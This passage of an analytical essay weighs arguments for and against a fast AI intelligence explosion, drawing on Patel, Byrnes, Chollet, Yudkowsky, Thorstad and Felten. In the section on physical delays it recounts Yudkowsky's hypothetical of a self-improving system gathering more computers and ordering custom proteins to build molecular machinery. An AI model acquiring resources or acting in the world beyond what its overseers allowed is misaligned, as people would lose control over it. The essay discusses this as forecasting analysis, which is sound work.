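Patel thinks present models learn too little on the job to replace most office workers. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel says that if a model could learn as people do, there might be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even without further progress in algorithms. Copies of the model would take different jobs throughout the economy, and the developer would combine what they learned.

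A model that pooled what its copies learned from surgery, law and thousands of other jobs would have more experience than any person or company. A hospital can't merge its surgeons' memories, and a law firm can't give a new employee everything its partners know. The model would also improve as it spread, because a better model would win more customers, and the extra copies working for them would gather more experience.

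Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much the later copies add. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel suggested that learning might follow a power law in the number of copies, so that going from a thousand copies to ten thousand would help about as much as going from a hundred thousand to a million. A commenter replied that some jobs keep producing surprises for much longer than others, and expected that in AI research even the billionth copy would notice something important that the others had missed. If that is right, pooling what the copies learn would work best in AI research, the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

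The argument also assumes that somebody has solved continual learning. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still held that AI systems can't do whole jobs as well as people if all they keep between sessions is written notes. Combining the lessons of a million copies would be harder than storing the lessons of one, because training on some lessons could overwrite others.

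Even if pooling worked perfectly, it might produce only one large jump. The model would quickly learn what people in every occupation already know how to do, which would make it superintelligent by most definitions. After that, it would have to discover things nobody knew, and the difficulty of those discoveries would again determine how fast it improved.

### Byrnes's brain-like learner

Byrnes doesn't believe language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different learning method that works like the brain's cortex. His main evidence is that the cortex seems to use much the same method throughout, and that the human genome is too small to specify a very complicated one. People later invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah.

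He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. Finding it could take a long time. But once an AI with this core does something impressive that language models can't, he guesses that reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. By contrast, the forecast AI 2027 puts the work at millions of person-years. He expects the new method to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, possibly in a single training run.

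In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be so low that ordinary human effort is enough for a fast take-off. AI that did AI research would only shorten an already short period. Strictly speaking, this would not be an intelligence explosion, because the speed would come from a discovery rather than from a loop in which AI speeds up AI development.

A critic asked why the last part of the work should be so much easier than the part before it. New methods usually have weak early versions, and researchers could combine these with language models, which would make the transition more gradual. The critic also estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing power. A developer could supply that quickly if it started small, but not if it already needed its largest data centre.

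Byrnes replied that any missing piece serious enough to prevent superintelligence would also keep the system from impressing anyone. Another participant compared this to taking apart a modern steam engine and copying the pieces one at a time, since the copy might do nothing until the last piece was in place. But the copy might instead run badly for years. The brain proves that a general, self-taught learner can exist, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to improve one far beyond the human level, and Byrnes admits that his figure of 30 person-years is a guess.

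### Why people have not exploded

People have general ability and learn throughout their lives, but nobody has become a runaway superintelligence through learning, so the two ingredients are not enough as people have them. Whether they would be enough in a machine depends on what limits people.

One explanation is that people can't improve their own brains. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could use its discoveries to give itself a larger brain, faster processing and better basic algorithms. On this explanation, people lack the ability to modify themselves or build better successors, and continual learning can't replace it.

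Another is that people copy skills slowly. A good engineer takes years to train another, and much of what she knows is lost, whereas a developer can copy an AI model exactly. In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers recalls a teacher in an audience at Berkeley who applied Good's argument to her own profession. If a superteacher could produce better teachers than anyone else, those teachers could produce better ones still, and there should be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted that proportionality holds for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the brain would probably reduce the gains further. The parody tests the proportionality thesis on learners who already have both ingredients, and the thesis seems to fail for them.

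Short lives are a third possibility. A scientist may spend 25 years learning what others have found and only 40 adding to it, and her successor has to start again from the beginning. This problem gets worse as knowledge grows. An AI model doesn't age, and its developers can give its successor the same training data along with everything the model learned.

History offers some support for the explanations based on copying and short lives. Writing, printing and larger populations let people keep and share more of what they learned, and progress sped up while their brains stayed the same. This favours Patel's argument, because his pooled learners would share what they learn far better than any society has. But the world economy has grown at a roughly constant rate in recent decades, even though communication has become much easier, so something else seems to be slowing people down. It could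 be their fixed brains, a limit an AI would escape, or the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, which an AI would also face.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would have some advantages, such as remembering more, but they would also find discoveries harder to make as the easy ones ran out.

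Thorstad finds the proportionality thesis poorly supported. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so the example doesn't show that better designers build machines that are better at design.

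Yudkowsky approaches the same question by analogy with the first nuclear reactor. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and the reaction sustains itself if k is above 1. For AI, k stands for the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence, and Yudkowsky describes three possibilities.

| Return on reinvestment | Yudkowsky's name for it | Expected result |
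|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each gain leads to a smaller one, and progress dies away |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | The world economy gradually grows faster as AI takes over more of its work |
| Well above 1, with quick reinvestment | Intelligence explosion | One system improves itself far faster than people can react |

Self-improvement would fizzle if returns were logarithmic. Suppose an AI that puts in w units of thought gains log(w) units of ability. With 1,000 units, it gains 6.908. If it reinvests that gain, it puts in 1,006.908 units and gains 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

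The reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not arrived late, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. The speed of growth therefore depends on the delay as well as the size of the return. Generation time limits an AI loop in much the same way.

Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes from evolution. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not become exponentially harder to find. He calls this summary incredibly oversimplified. This evidence also concerns how hard it was for evolution to improve brains, and an AI might run out of easy improvements to its own design much sooner.

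Thorstad's figures for chips support his point that research gets harder, but they don't show that a self-improvement loop would die out. Over 43 years, the research effort needed to keep transistor counts doubling at the same pace rose about 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip rose more than two million-fold. If chips had been doing the research, their research output could have kept pace with the difficulty by growing only as fast as the fifth root of their capacity. People did the research, and chips couldn't replace them, but the calculation shows why falling productivity alone doesn't refute an explosion. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include falling productivity.

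The computer scientist Edward Felten doubts that the supply of useful work would grow fast enough. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, he noted that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while both computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only steady gains in its ability to design. He puts this as

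dI/dt ∝ log(I)

in which case intelligence grows only slightly faster than in a straight line. Felten finds this very plausible but says that nobody can know for sure. Thorstad reports the same pattern for Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

This evidence depends on the scale used. A 100-point lead in Elo means winning about 64% of games, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. Chess programs' steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had anticipated the general problem that any measure on which his argument succeeds has a logarithmic version on which it fails.

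An explosion depends on how much sooner each improvement makes the next one arrive, which neither chess scale measures. Estimates of the returns to software research do address this, and most of them lie close to the line between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. They support neither Felten's logarithm nor great confidence in Chalmers's chain.

Thorstad's other main argument is that a sustained explosion would be extraordinary, so the claim that one will happen needs extraordinary evidence. A well-known model from 1960 fitted past population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion. This is a good reason not to extend a curve indefinitely. But Thorstad is disputing the claim that AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he allows that falling productivity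 may not stop AI from going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A few years of accelerating progress would not create a gap of several orders of magnitude, but it could still leave people far behind.

### Chollet on environment and friction

Chollet argued in 2017 that a brain in a jar can't make itself arbitrarily intelligent, because intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture. Children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. On this view, a system that improved only its own program would soon be held back by its surroundings.

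In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky agreed that no mind works independently of its environment, but said that some minds work in far more environments than others. People function on the Moon, though nothing in their evolution prepared them for it, because the same laws of physics hold there. They might be bad at moving an octopus's body directly, but could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console.

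He illustrated degrees of generality with a biased coin. One program always predicts heads with a probability of 73%. Another follows a rule from the mathematician Laplace, under which the chance of heads after M heads and N tails is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The fixed program is perfect for one coin but useless for most others. Laplace's rule starts at 50% and needs a couple of hundred throws to get close to 73%, but it works equally well for any other bias. A person is more general still, because she would notice a repeated pattern, such as one head followed by two tails, that Laplace's rule would miss. Each increase in generality has a small disadvantage and, in a world with patterns, a large benefit.

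Yudkowsky didn't think that children raised in the wild show that intelligence must come from culture. Human brains evolved with other people present, so there was no selection for brains that develop without them. Humanity also had no outside teachers, so people built culture by teaching themselves, through something like self-play.

This reply deals well with the claim that intelligence can't be general, but it is less effective against Benthall's practical worry that an AI depends on its surroundings for better data and faster hardware. Civilisation did teach itself, but it did so by planting crops, sailing ships and running experiments over thousands of years.

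Chollet also argued that systems that improve themselves run into growing friction. His main example is science. The number of researchers has grown exponentially and their tools have improved, but in his view they make important discoveries at about the same rate as before. As a field grows, its remaining problems get harder and its members spend more time keeping up with one another. He concluded that such systems improve at a steady rate or level off.

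Yudkowsky replied that world economic output contradicts this, because it has grown exponentially for a long time. He is right that the economy improves itself and that its growth hasn't slowed to linear. But steady exponential growth fits his own term "combustion" better than an explosion. Chollet's examples are also made up of people, who get no cleverer as science advances and find it harder to coordinate as their numbers grow. AIs doing research could avoid some of that friction by sharing memories directly, but not the part that comes from problems getting harder.

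### Computing power for experiments

To run a million copies of a good researcher, an AI laboratory has to use computers that it could otherwise have used for experiments. If the copies have nothing to test their ideas on, most of them will be idle or guessing. Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, which the previous section applied to different research tasks, to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computers, and research can grow without limit. If it is below 1, research has a ceiling that only more computers can raise.

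Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in 2025 by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as relative prices changed from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline estimate of about 2.6 would allow an explosion to continue on the same computers, but their alternative estimate of about zero would rule that out.

The two conflict because they count experiments differently. The baseline counts all the computing power that a laboratory uses for research. The alternative divides that by the computing power needed to train a leading model, on the assumption that only experiments near that scale are informative. Suppose a laboratory's research computing and the computing needed to train its largest models both grow a hundredfold. The laboratory can then do a hundred times as much experimental work by the baseline measure, but only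 the same number of useful experiments by the alternative, however many researchers it has.

Which measure is right depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this, and four companies over a decade provide little data. Researchers test many ideas on small models first, so an elasticity of zero looks too pessimistic. But some methods work only at large scale, and the baseline doesn't account for them. The true elasticity is probably between zero and the baseline estimate, a range that includes values above and below 1.

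Better researchers might need fewer experiments. They could find faults in the code before a run starts, stop a failing run early and choose more informative tests. These savings could be large at first, since people waste a lot of computing power, but even a perfectly chosen experiment uses some. Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to efficiency fell below 1 when he counted computing power as an input, so this bottleneck alone could determine whether progress accelerates.

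Byrnes's scenario would avoid this problem if he is right about how little computing power a brain-like learner needs. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train such a system to human level, perhaps in a couple of weeks. Experiments would then be cheap enough for tens of thousands of groups to run. His guess depends on his view of what the brain computes, which many researchers dispute. No existing system comes close to that efficiency.

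### Waiting for the physical world

Some feedback takes time however intelligent the learner is. A chip factory takes years to build, and a crop takes a season to grow. Pooling the experience of many copies can't shorten either wait. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mining materials, building plants and equipment, and generating and distributing large amounts of energy. AI may speed up each of these, but he doubts that anyone could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. Felten argues that benefits also lag behind computing power, which has improved about ten-billion-fold. Health has improved much more slowly, because each doubling of computing power does less for health than the last.

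Yudkowsky answers that the physical world matters less at the start. A system could first rewrite its software or obtain more existing computers, neither of which requires a new factory. By the time those gains ran out, it might be clever enough to find faster ways to act in the physical world. In his example, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery. Such services can be quick, but the example assumes that the proteins work more or less as designed. Biologists usually need many rounds of testing, and each would take at least another 72 hours.

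Physical delay is therefore a weak objection to an explosion in software, though it gives strong reason to doubt that everything else would change as fast. Reed's argument about missing data supports the same conclusion. A general system would cope with the delay better than a narrow one, because it could work on chips, robots and power supplies while it waited for results elsewhere.

### Feedback loops in 2026

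Cunningham and co-authors judged in September 2026 that feedback loops in AI development were getting stronger but were not strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. This is consistent with the laboratories' own figures, in which AI leads a growing minority of the research and people still choose the research's direction.

Their judgement doesn't test whether the two ingredients together are enough, because no present system fully has both. Leading models are broad, but they don't retain what they learn in use, and they do only part of the work of building their successors. A self-improvement loop that is weak while people do most of the work could become much stronger once they do very little of it, because human work is what slows it. It could also stay weak if computing power or the difficulty of finding new ideas became the limit instead. The most useful evidence would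 be how the time between comparable improvements changes as the human share of the work falls.
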